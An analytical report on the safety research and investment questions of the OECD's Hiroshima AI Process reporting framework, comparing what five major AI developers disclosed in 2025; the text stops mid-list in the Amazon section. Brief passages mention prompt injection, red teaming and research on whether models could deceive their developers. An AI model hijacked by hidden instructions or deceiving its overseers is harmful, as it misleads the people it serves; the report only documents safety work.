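# Safety research and investment questions in the OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct

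## What is the OECD reporting framework, and who reports under it?

The OECD reporting framework is a public questionnaire about how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. Organisations fill it in voluntarily, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes their answers online. The questions follow the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 issued the Code in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), so many documents call the scheme the HAIP reporting framework.

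The OECD opened version 1 of the questionnaire on 7 February 2025, and 25 organisations reported under it that year. The OECD (2026) launched a streamlined version 2.0 in May 2026. Section 6, one of seven in version 1, covered research and investment in AI safety. A reader who wants to know how much money, staff and computing power a company puts into safety would look there first.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the questionnaire

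G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. The Code followed within six months: the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) carries the date 30 October, and the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the Code in a joint statement together with a set of guiding principles. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is guidance for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. In shortened form, its 11 actions are:

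1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish the capabilities and limitations of systems, and the uses for which they are and are not suitable.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on AI governance, risk management and privacy.
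6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats.
7. Develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research that mitigates societal, safety and security risks, and investment in effective mitigation.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
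10. Help to develop, and where appropriate adopt, international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Section 6 of the questionnaire covers action 8. Research on child protection, privacy, bias, disinformation and democratic values counts towards this action, as does work on the safety and security of the AI systems themselves. The action does not specify how much an organisation should spend.

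The Code has no enforcement mechanism. G7 governments called on organisations to follow it while the governments worked on more lasting rules, and promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others. Ministers went further at a meeting in Verona and Trento on 15 March 2024. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually known as the Trento Declaration, they undertook to introduce mechanisms for monitoring how organisations apply the Code, with OECD support. The monitoring was meant to foster accountability and to help understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness", and would cover only organisations that chose to commit to the Code. G7 leaders repeated the commitment at their Apulia summit that year.

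A task force of 17 organisations helped shape the questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists them, and many were developers that the questions would later address: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others included research institutes and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management.

The OECD (2024) then announced a pilot, which ran until 6 September 2024. Its opening date is given as 9 July in the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) but as 19 July in the OECD's own findings. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. G7 members decided to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid.

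Most of the criticism concerned the form itself. According to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), fourteen of the twenty participants wanted repetitive questions merged, and twelve wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of ambiguous terms such as "advanced AI systems". Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of them worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive information. Participants also suggested letting organisations choose a disclosure level, including one at which the OECD would publish only aggregate results. Version 1 instead made every answer public and told organisations to leave out confidential material, which matters for any question about budgets or staffing.

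At the launch, the OECD (2025) said that companies could for the first time provide "comparable information" on their risk management. Thirteen companies had already pledged to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. The OECD set 15 April 2025 as the date for the first reports and accepted later ones on a rolling basis.

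### Filling in, checking and listing

Version 1 had 39 questions. Apart from Section 6, its sections covered risk identification and evaluation; risk management and information security; transparency reporting; organisational governance and incident management; content authentication; and the use of AI to advance human and global interests. Some were yes-or-no questions with space for an explanation, and others were fully open. The form had no page limit, and each organisation decided whether to write about particular models or the company as a whole, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That paper, by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two policy research organisations in Washington, is the fullest outside study of the scheme.

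The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the seven-section form takes roughly three to four hours to complete, depending on how readily an organisation can gather the information. That looks optimistic for some organisations. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), three Japanese academics, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, interviewed staff at 11 of the reporting companies in April and May 2025, mostly the people who had drafted the answers. Some had mainly rearranged public material, while others had to collect new data and write additional documents. Several Japanese companies had difficulty explaining the exercise to their own departments and coordinating the replies. The finished reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

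To report under version 1, an organisation had to be based in an OECD member country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an international forum for cooperation on AI policy), or in a country that adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. It had to answer every question and attest that the information was accurate to the best of its knowledge when it submitted the report. The OECD then published the report in full.

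The OECD Secretariat, the staff who run the scheme, checked that the organisation was based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it had answered all the questions, and that links and other supporting materials were accessible. Under the rules, the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD could ask for supporting information that it would not publish, but it was not required to ask.

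In practice, the completeness check was light. TELUS Digital, the digital services arm of the Canadian telecoms group TELUS, marked multiple sections "not applicable", saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems, and its report was published with the others. An organisation could therefore meet the requirement to answer every question without disclosing anything on a given subject.

In return, participants got a public listing. The OECD displayed their names, logos and reports on its website under what it calls the HAIP Brand. The listing was neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices or systems nor a certificate that it complied with the Code. The OECD could remove an organisation on any of four grounds:

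- It turned out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It had not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It failed to respond in time to a request for a complementary submission.
- It had acted out of line with its report, or had given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the last of these concerns what a report contains, and it seems unlikely to apply often. The Secretariat did not verify answers, so evidence that one was false would normally have to come from a journalist, researcher, regulator or employee. Removal was the only penalty in the rules.

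OECD documents differ in how firmly they call for yearly renewal. The rules required a new report at least every 12 months, whereas the launch announcement said organisations were "welcome to update their reports annually", and the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* referred to "annual reporting expectations". These statements are consistent if renewal was a condition of staying on the list. Reporting was voluntary, and a company that stopped risked losing only its place on the list.

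### The first round

Sources give four different totals for the first round, each correct as of its date. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, though it lists 20 names because Rakuten appears twice. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates their publication to April 2025, as do Ema and colleagues, but Bogen and colleagues date it to the beginning of May.

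The OECD's list of reports accounts for the rest. TELUS Digital became the 20th on 28 May. The OECD's working paper *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, examined those 20 reports. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA followed between 15 October and 18 November, bringing the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, became the 25th on 29 December.

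The OECD's later *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the working paper as an analysis of all 25 reports, but the paper's abstract refers to 20. The difference matters because Amazon, one of the largest AI developers in the scheme, reported too late to be included in the analysis.

| Country | Reports | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank |
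| United States | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake (a division of Palo Alto Research) |
| Canada | 2 | TELUS, TELUS Digital |
| Germany | 2 | Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai |
| Denmark | 1 | Milestone |
| India | 1 | Infosys |
| Israel | 1 | AI21 Labs |
| Romania | 1 | MGOIT |
| South Korea | 1 | Fayston Preparatory School |

Japan and the United States supplied 16 of the 25. France, Italy and the United Kingdom, all G7 members, had no organisation on the list. All thirteen companies that pledged to report did so, although Amazon's report is dated 31 October, more than six months after the April date.

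Most participants were large organisations. Among the first 24, Bogen and colleagues counted 18 large organisations (250 or more employees), three medium-sized ones (50 to 249) and three with fewer than ten employees. Including Infosys, 19 participants were large. None had between 10 and 49 employees, the size of many AI start-ups.

The size of these organisations is a poor guide to what they do with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train some of the world's most capable models. KDDI and SoftBank are telecoms operators. Data Privacy and AI is a consultancy that used its report to describe the advice it gives to clients, and Fayston is a school. The Code addresses developers of the most advanced systems, but the framework is open to organisations that develop or deploy "advanced AI systems". The group is so varied because the OECD defines that term broadly enough to include almost any software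 that infers outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions from the data it receives. In Section 6, a company with a large safety research programme therefore faced the same questions as a firm with no research of its own.

Companies also wrote for different readers. From their interviews with companies, Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business customers and technical partners, the general public, and the company's own staff. Some companies wanted to show that they followed emerging international norms. Others had procurement in mind and wrote for their clients' engineers and compliance officers. Many valued the exercise chiefly because it made their departments talk to each other. None of the five audiences closely matches someone trying to find out what a company spends on safety, though one interviewee said that interest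 from shareholders and institutional investors could become a strong reason to take part.

Several important developers are missing from the 25, including Meta, xAI (which makes the Grok models) and the French company Mistral AI. The 25 also include no developer based in China. The absence of Meta and Mistral AI is more striking because both sat on the task force that helped to shape the questionnaire, though fewer than half of its 17 members submitted a report in the first round. The scheme does not require companies to explain why they did not report. By 19 November 2026, the OECD's list still had no report from Meta, xAI or Mistral AI.

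## What do the research and investment questions ask, and what do they leave out?

Section 6 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (the blank version 1 form) has four questions, and an organisation could answer all of them fully and truthfully without giving any numbers. The form links the section to Actions 1, 7 and 8 of the Code. No other section cites Action 8, so an organisation's answers to these four questions are, in effect, all it reports about that action.

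### The questions and the Code

Action 8 of the G7's code calls on organisations to "Prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" and to "prioritize investment in effective mitigation measures". Its explanatory text adds that organisations commit to "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety, security and trustworthiness. They also commit to developing tools that reduce risk, and to managing risks that include environmental and climate impacts.

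Question 6a is based on a different action. It begins "How does your organization advance research and investment" and then lists security, safety, bias and disinformation, fairness, explainability and interpretability, transparency, robustness, and/or trustworthiness. (Explainability and interpretability concern whether people can work out why a system produced a given output. Robustness concerns whether it keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions.) The list comes almost word for word from the end of Action 1, under which organisations should "endeavor to advance research and investment" in these subjects, but there are two differences. Action 1 refers to robustness and trustworthiness "against misuse", while 6a omits that qualification, so general work on reliability also qualifies. And 6a has "and/or" where the Code has "and", so an organisation can write about only one item.

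Question 6b asks how the organisation collaborates on and invests in research on content authentication and provenance, meaning techniques such as watermarks that show where a piece of content came from and whether AI generated it. The question is based on a sentence in Action 7 about investing in research to advance the field. Section 5 already asks which of these techniques an organisation uses, so 6b only adds a question about research on them.

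The closest match to Action 8 is question 6c: "Does your organization participate in projects, collaborations, and investments in research" that support safety, security and trustworthiness, as well as tools for evaluating and mitigating risk? The reply field is open, but "yes" would answer the question as worded. Bogen and colleagues found that many questions in the framework took this "Does your organization do X?" form and drew out little detail about what companies do. They attributed this partly to the wording and partly to the companies' own choices. Questions 6a and 6c also overlap. A joint safety project with a university fits either, and the form has no instruction about where to report it.

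Question 6d asks what "research or investment" the organisation is pursuing to minimise socio-economic and/or environmental risks from AI. Job losses, for example, are a socio-economic risk, and the electricity consumption of data centres is an environmental one. Question 7a, which is in Section 7 and falls under Action 9, is worded similarly but asks about maximising benefits. The two questions overlap. A company that retrains workers whose jobs AI has changed could describe the programme as either reducing a risk or spreading a benefit, and so could choose whether to count it as safety investment.

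Respondents were asked for more concrete evidence about the benefits of AI than about safety research. All four questions on benefits, in Section 7, end with "Please provide examples", but none of the questions on safety research, in Section 6, does.

Action 8 refers to children, vulnerable groups and democratic values, but the questionnaire does not mention them. Action 8 also encourages organisations to share their research on reducing risk, and a question about that appears in Section 4, on governance.

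### "Prioritise" is a claim about allocation

Prioritising safety research means putting it ahead of other work when resources are scarce, so whether a company does this depends on how much its other work receives. For example, a company might double its safety spending from $10 million to $20 million while its whole research budget grows from $100 million to $400 million. In reply to 6a, it could truthfully report that it had doubled its spending on safety, even though safety's share of the budget had fallen from 10% to 5%.

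The Section 6 questions ask "how", "does" and "what", but none asks what priority an organisation gives to safety research and investment. The word "prioritize" occurs only once in the questionnaire, in 7c, which concerns AI projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Section 6 also has no follow-up questions like those elsewhere in the form, which ask how often an organisation reviews its security measures and updates its public documentation.

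Besides devoting a share of its budget to safety, a company can show that safety is a priority by holding back a new model until its safety work catches up. This could cost the company a great deal without adding to its safety budget. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) treats such delays as one way of paying for safety and gives the example of Anthropic, which told US securities regulators that it has delayed releases so that safety measures keep pace with capabilities. Section 6 has no question about delays either.

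### What counts as safety research

Researchers disagree about what "AI safety" covers. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives a simple definition that includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. It also argues that safety researchers and governance organisations often use a narrower concept in practice, even if many of them would accept the simple definition.

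The definition of safety affects which papers count as safety research, as two studies that used language models to sort papers show. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a broad definition covering the whole life of a model, and its eight categories of safety and reliability research include "ethics and bias" and "privacy and security". *Whose Safety?* (2026) limited safety to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It describes this as the dominant definition in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers. A paper on racial bias in chatbots would count as safety research in the first study but usually as ethics in the second.

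Question 6a is fairly broad, listing bias and fairness along with safety. Content moderation also fits. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least three meanings of "AI safety" in the literature it reviewed, including the detection of hateful, sexual, extremist or otherwise harmful content. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists content moderation filters among the mechanisms for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Question 6a also includes security, which that paper treats as a separate field with its own research priorities.

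A company might therefore use the same text box to describe a team that filters hate speech, a team that defends its servers against intruders and a team that studies whether a model could deceive its developers. That breadth is defensible, because the Code covers all of this work. But a large online business would pay for moderation and cybersecurity even without the Code, and both can be big operations. If an answer describes all three teams together, a reader cannot tell how large the team studying deception is.

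### What no question requests

Section 6 does not distinguish research from routine work. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), its guide to collecting statistics on research and development, does so by defining the subject as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge". To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Routine blood tests for a medical check-up do not qualify, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug does. By the same reasoning, inventing a better bias test would be research, while running a standard one on each new model would be routine work.

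It also leaves out the things that would turn a description into a measurement:

- No question requests an amount of money or explains what "investment" includes. It could mean wages, grants, security equipment or a stake in a start-up.
- No question requests a number of staff. The OECD manual distinguishes headcount from full-time equivalents, and employees from outside contributors. Ten researchers who each spend one day a week on safety are ten people by headcount but two full-time equivalents.
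- Computing power does not appear at all, although Gan points out that safety research competes for the same chips with the development of stronger models and with paying customers.
- There is no denominator, the total against which to set a safety figure. For countries, the OECD manual divides spending on research and development by gross domestic product.
- There is no reporting period. First-round reports appeared over about eight months, and a phrase such as "we invest heavily" could refer to any year.
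- There is no definition of safety research, so each organisation decides what to include.

In two lines, the questionnaire could have asked for the number of full-time safety researchers in the previous year and explained who counts as one. It would be unreasonable to hold a voluntary questionnaire to the standard of official statistics. The Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to R&D statistics, runs to hundreds of pages, while the OECD expected organisations to complete the whole form in an afternoon.

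The denominator is the easiest of these to overlook, because a percentage looks complete without one. Gan's paper mentions three figures that seem comparable but have different denominators. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to work on aligning superintelligent AI. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

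These figures are shares of different totals. Anthropic's estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week and leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of all its computing power that week would be smaller. OpenAI's 20% referred to the computing power it had secured by the date of the pledge, to be used over four years. As the company acquired more chips, that commitment became a smaller share of its total computing power. Bengio and colleagues' proposal concerns budgets, which also pay for salaries. None of the three figures can be used to check the others without more information.

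### One company, four shares

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of denominator. The table below gives one year of invented figures for an invented company, using the narrow definition of safety research.

| Measure | Safety research | Total | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $60 million | $1,200 million on all research | 5% |
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 90 | 600 research staff | 15% |
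| Computing power | 4 million chip-hours | 200 million chip-hours for research | 2% |
| Grants to outsiders | $9 million | $15 million in research grants | 60% |

All four shares describe the same safety effort. The $60 million consists of $36 million for the 90 staff, $15 million for chips and $9 million in grants. Safety's share of staff is much higher than its share of computing power because, in this example, safety researchers run smaller experiments than the colleagues who train new models. Chips account for $750 million of the research budget, which lowers the spending share towards the computing share. The 60% figure is high, but it is a share of a very small programme.

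Comparing safety research with other totals widens the range further. If the company uses another 300 million chip-hours to serve customers, safety research accounts for 0.8% of all its computing power. If it has 3,000 employees, the 90 safety researchers are 3% of them. The broad definition in 6a has the opposite effect. If the company also spends $90 million on content moderation and $150 million on cybersecurity, it could report $300 million of investment in safety, security and trust, five times the original amount. All of these figures are accurate, but a company free to choose among them has an obvious reason to publish the 60% or the $300 million, and a reader who sees only one figure cannot work out the others.

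Version 1 did not require it to publish any of them. The same invented company could answer 6a like this:

> We advance research and investment in all of these areas. Our safety team studies how to align models with users' intentions and how to interpret the models' internal workings. Our security staff test our systems against attack and share what they learn with industry partners. We examine our models for bias and unfair treatment before each release, and we invest in tools that detect disinformation. We publish documentation on what our models can and cannot do. Our grants programme also supports university research on robustness and trustworthy AI.

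The answer covers every item listed in 6a. The OECD Secretariat does not assess the substance of answers, so it would have no reason to return this one. Assuming the answer is true, it would still be true if the company had nine safety researchers instead of 90, or if it cut its grants from $9 million to $90,000.

Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measurements to the framework in January 2026, a few months before version 2.0 replaced the form. One more sentence would have provided such a measurement for this company: "In 2025, 90 of our 600 research staff, in full-time equivalents, worked on alignment, interpretability and robustness." No question asked for these figures, although the open text field had room for them.

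## What did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon say about safety resources in 2025?

None of the five companies disclosed how much it spent on its own safety research, or how much computing power that research used. Only Microsoft gave a staff count, in an answer about training. Most of the money the companies mentioned went to outsiders as research grants, cloud-computing credits or contributions to shared funds. Several of the largest sums had little to do with safety.

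Bogen and colleagues listed 60 pages for Microsoft's report, 30 for OpenAI's, 28 for Google's, 23 for Amazon's and 10 for Anthropic's. The longer reports did not contain more figures on safety research. Amazon named four sums for research on safety or fairness, more than any of the others, while OpenAI gave no sums in its Section 6 answers.

### OpenAI

In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 15 April, the answer to 6a is the only detailed one on safety research. OpenAI wrote that it invests "heavily in internal research" on deploying its most capable models safely, and listed four areas:

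- **Robustness and red teaming.** Dedicated teams attack OpenAI's own models to find out how they fail. They look, for example, for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model.
- **Transparency and interpretability.** Researchers study what happens inside models. OpenAI linked to work on explaining individual neurons and on extracting concepts from GPT-4.
- **Bias and fairness.** Staff test whether models treat demographic groups differently, and use the results in developing models and moderation systems.
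- **Misuse and abuse.** Staff study how people might use models to cause harm, and disrupt such activity when they find it.

OpenAI's only indication of scale is the word "heavily". It did not say how many people work in the dedicated teams, and it gave no budget for any of the four areas.

OpenAI also said that it gives grants and fellowships for outside work on safety, fairness and interpretability. It said it also develops tests and methods with universities and non-profits, and runs challenge programmes to draw more people into safety research. It did not name the recipients of its funding or give the amounts.

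OpenAI answered 6b and 6c only by referring to its answer to 5b, the question on how an organisation labels AI-generated content. There, OpenAI described its seat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that develops a standard for recording where media came from. It also described its audio and video watermarks and its place on a US task force on synthetic content. This answer is relevant to 6b, but most of it is about using labelling techniques rather than researching them.

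OpenAI's cross-reference to 5b leaves 6c largely unanswered, because 6c covers research on safety, security and trustworthiness in general. OpenAI had more relevant material elsewhere in its report. Under 1h, it described agreements from August 2024 with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes to collaborate on safety research and testing. Under 1c, it described tests of its o1 model by two independent organisations, METR and Apollo. The reference to 5b may have been a mistake.

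OpenAI's 5b answer mentions a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which it launched with Microsoft. The fund supports public education about AI, a topic covered in Section 7, through organisations such as AARP, a US association for older people, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy. OpenAI did not say how much of the $2 million was its own, and it did not describe any safety research that the fund supports. A reader who follows the reference from 6c to 5b could easily mistake the $2 million for a safety research budget.

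In its answer to 6d, OpenAI mentioned joint research projects on the economic and social effects of advanced AI, and said that much of this work was at an early stage. A new Chief Economist, who joined in November 2024, had also set up research on how AI affects individuals, organisations and communities. OpenAI gave no budget or team size, and did not mention environmental risks, which the "and/or" in the question allowed it to leave out. It referred to this answer in its reply to 7a, so it used the same research as an example of both reducing AI's risks and increasing its benefits.

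OpenAI's most specific figure on safety work is under 1c, where the company reports working with more than 100 external red teamers before launching GPT-4o. The testers spoke 45 languages between them, came from 29 countries, and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI did not report their hours or pay.

OpenAI also mentioned support without giving amounts, including a grant programme for cybersecurity research, rewards for people who report security flaws, and its role as a founding partner of ROOST, a project that provides free online safety tools. The report does not mention the company's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to aligning superintelligent AI, although question 6a would have been an obvious place to report progress on it.

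### Anthropic

Anthropic answered all four questions by naming parts of its Transparency Hub, an area of its own website. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), also dated 15 April, each of the four answers is a single sentence beginning "Please see". They point to these sections:

| Question | Sections of the Transparency Hub |
|---|---|
| 6a | Public Benefit Research and Support; also four sections on identifying risks, assessing them, technical standards and public reporting about AI systems |
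| 6b | Transparency of AI Generation |
| 6c | Risk Assessment and Mitigation |
| 6d | Public Benefit Research and Support; Economic Impact Research |

Judging by their titles, most of the sections under 6a concern how Anthropic tests and documents its own models. Only "Public Benefit Research and Support" sounds like it might cover grants or other funding.

Three of the four answers also repeat references that Anthropic gave elsewhere. For 6b, it named the same section as for 5b, on labelling AI-generated content. Its answer to 6c, on taking part in safety research, is identical to its answer to 2a, on how an organisation addresses risks in its own systems, although these are different activities. Its answer to 6d is identical to its answer to 7a, on the benefits of AI.

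The PDF of Anthropic (2025) shows the web addresses behind the references. All four Section 6 answers link to the same page, headed "Voluntary Commitments", where a reader has to find the named section. The OECD published the references but not the linked text, so its record does not show what Anthropic was disclosing there about resources in April 2025. The page may have changed since then, because Anthropic wrote under 3a that it updates the Hub with each new model.

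The other six sections of Anthropic's report contain no figure for money, staff, computing power or grants either. Where Anthropic wrote in its own words, it mostly described policies. Under 4b, for example, it said, without giving a headcount, that all staff receive security and privacy training and learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks as its models grow more capable.

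Anthropic wrote under 4a that it builds its large models "in order to conduct empirical safety research" as well as to sell useful products. On that reasoning, part of the cost of training every new model could count as safety spending, so a safety budget would be hard to define. Anthropic's 2026 estimate of safety's share of its research computing power relied on a much narrower idea of safety work. The company gave no comparable figure in its 2025 report.

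### Google

In its answer to 6a in the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 18 April, Google wrote that it continuously invests in responsible AI and has published more than 300 papers on the subject. It described recent research on three topics: the effects of new capabilities such as AI agents, emerging risks in areas such as cybersecurity and misinformation, and how people misuse generative AI.

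The number of papers measures the research's output, not the resources that went into it. Google did not say over what period the papers appeared or how many people wrote them. "Responsible AI" is broader than safety, and under 4g Google described "many" of the papers, not all, as relevant to addressing or managing risk. Google (2025) had already published the total in a February update on AI responsibility.

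In its answer to 6a, Google also mentioned the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers for work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Google founded the fund with partners in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. Google did not give the fund's size in 6a and referred readers to 1h, but it wrote in 1f that the fund started with $10 million. It did not say how much of this it had contributed.

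In its answer to 6b, Google described its seat on the C2PA steering committee and its decision to open-source SynthID Text, its tool for watermarking AI-written text. The release let other developers use research that Google had already paid for, but Google did not say in the answer how much that research cost.

In reply to 6c, Google wrote that it invests in projects on safety, security and trustworthiness, and supports outside research. Its main example was the 2024 Google Academic Research Awards, but it did not say how much money it awarded or how many people received it. *Introducing the first Google Academic Research Award winners* (Gardner and Grainger, 2024) had already reported that the awards went to 143 researchers from 87 institutions. That figure does not show how many people Google was paying to study AI safety, because the awards also cover subjects such as climate change,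 education and quantum computing.

In its answer to 6d, Google mostly refers readers to its research website. It gives one example, a study of the greenhouse gas emissions of its AI chips, from manufacture to disposal, and of how successive generations have become more efficient. The study fits the environmental part of the question, but Google does not mention AI's effect on jobs.

Google reported its largest sums in Section 7, where the form asked for examples. They were a $120 million commitment to AI education and training around the world and a $25 million call for proposals from organisations using AI to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Each is larger than the AI Safety Fund's initial $10 million, which came from Google and others.

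Under 1f, Google also said that external groups tested its Gemini 1.5 model, with some testers working full-time and others one or two days a week. It did not say how many testers there were. OpenAI disclosed that number for GPT-4o, but not the testers' hours. Estimating the amount of work would require both figures and the length of the tests.

In its answer to question 1h, Google also described the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members would "collectively invest in AI security research". All five companies were among the founding members. Google did not say how much this investment would be.

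### Microsoft

Of the five reports, only Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 15 April, gives a headcount of staff working on responsible AI. The figure appears outside Section 6, under 4b, which asks whether staff receive training on governance and risk management. Microsoft wrote that its Responsible AI Community had grown by 33% to over 540 employees since its previous transparency report, published in May 2024. More than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time, and the number of full-time staff had risen by 36.7%.

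These figures imply that the community had roughly 400 members in spring 2024 and that more than 270 people worked on responsible AI full-time a year later. Microsoft did not say how much time the other members spent on it.

The community of 540 employees includes the AI Red Team and people from Microsoft Research, but also the staff who make sure that product teams follow company policy, so not all of them are safety researchers. Microsoft attributed the growth to investment in engineering, research, policy and customer engagement, without giving a number for each. It also did not say how many of its employees work on AI, so a reader cannot calculate the community's share.

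Microsoft's answer to 6a is by far the longest of the five. Much of it summarises research from 2024 on finding, measuring and managing risks. One project produced a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. Others studied overreliance on AI and the risks of using chatbots for emotional support. The answer is specific about what researchers studied but gives no budget or team size for any project.

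Microsoft's answer also covers work with a weaker connection to safety, including its AI Frontiers lab, which works on making AI systems more capable and efficient as well as more reliable. The answer devotes three paragraphs to PromptWizard, a tool that automatically improves the instructions people give to models. Microsoft reported that the tool's average accuracy fell from 87% to 81.9% when it had five examples to learn from instead of 25. Microsoft gave no comparable detail about the resources behind its safety research.

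The figures in Microsoft's 6a answer mostly concern support for outside researchers. The largest is $20 million in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft committed the credits to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives universities and non-profits access to computing power and data. A credit's value normally reflects the price customers pay, so the credits probably cost Microsoft less than $20 million.

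Microsoft had so far awarded 38 grants under this $20 million commitment, which covers AI research in general. The recipients worked on protein design, drug discovery, earth sciences, education and agriculture, among other subjects. Microsoft listed privacy, safety and security last and did not say how many grants went to them, so the share spent on safety is unknown.

Microsoft's answer also describes two other programmes without giving their budgets. The AI & Society Fellows programme brought 24 outside scholars into 13 research collaborations with Microsoft staff. Accelerating Foundation Models Research, which gives academics access to large models, had supported 123 institutions in 19 countries and led to more than 300 papers. Its three goals were to make AI safer and more closely aligned with human values, improve interaction between people and AI, and speed up scientific discovery.

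In its answer to 6b, Microsoft wrote that it had co-founded C2PA and co-chaired it from the start. It said an internal committee was studying how well different labelling techniques resist attempts to remove or fake them. Microsoft referred to its "investment" in a watermarking feature without giving an amount. Its answer to 6c largely repeats the opening of 6a, including the 13 collaborations and 24 fellows. Microsoft said there that its list of research investments was not exhaustive.

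The largest sum in the five companies' Section 6 answers is in Microsoft's reply to 6d. Microsoft wrote that it was working with G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, on a $1 billion digital initiative in Kenya, but did not give its own share. Microsoft listed the project under a heading about building digital infrastructure so that more people can use AI for sustainability. That is a potential benefit of AI, whereas 6d is about reducing its risks.

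Other parts of Microsoft's answer fit the question better. The company described using timber and other low-carbon materials in its data centres, and an agreement to add 10.5 gigawatts of renewable energy to the grid. It also mentioned Fairlearn, a free toolkit from 2020 that helps developers find and reduce unfairness in AI systems.

Microsoft's report also contains several larger numbers that a reader could mistake for safety resources. Under 2g, Microsoft wrote that its threat intelligence community has more than 10,000 security researchers, analysts and threat hunters, nearly 20 times the size of its Responsible AI Community. They work on cyberattacks in general, not only attacks on AI systems. Under 7a, it reported giving $4.7 billion in grants, discounted software and services over the past year to support internet access, digital skills and related work. Under 5b, it listed the same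 $2 million fund as OpenAI, which it described as being for AI education for voters and vulnerable communities. Adding up the figures in the two reports would count that fund twice.

Microsoft also reported that employees referred 396 uses of AI to a specialist team in 2024 as potentially sensitive or high-risk. It described the team's range of expertise but not its size, so the figure does not show how much staff time each case received.

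### Amazon

Amazon put its figures where a reader would look for them, in the answer to 6a. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 31 October, about six months later than the other four, and the OECD still listed it as Amazon's only report on 19 November 2026. It focuses on the company's Nova models, but most of the programmes in Section 6 are not specific to Nova. They include four sums for outside research:

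- $20 million for a three-year programme on fairness in AI, which Amazon funded jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency. It supported 70 academics at more than 40 institutions and led to 283 publications.
- $5 million in computing credits for the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that develops ways to test the safety of large models.
- £5 million for the Alignment Project, an international research effort led by the UK's AI Security Institute. It aims to make AI systems behave predictably and in line with human values.
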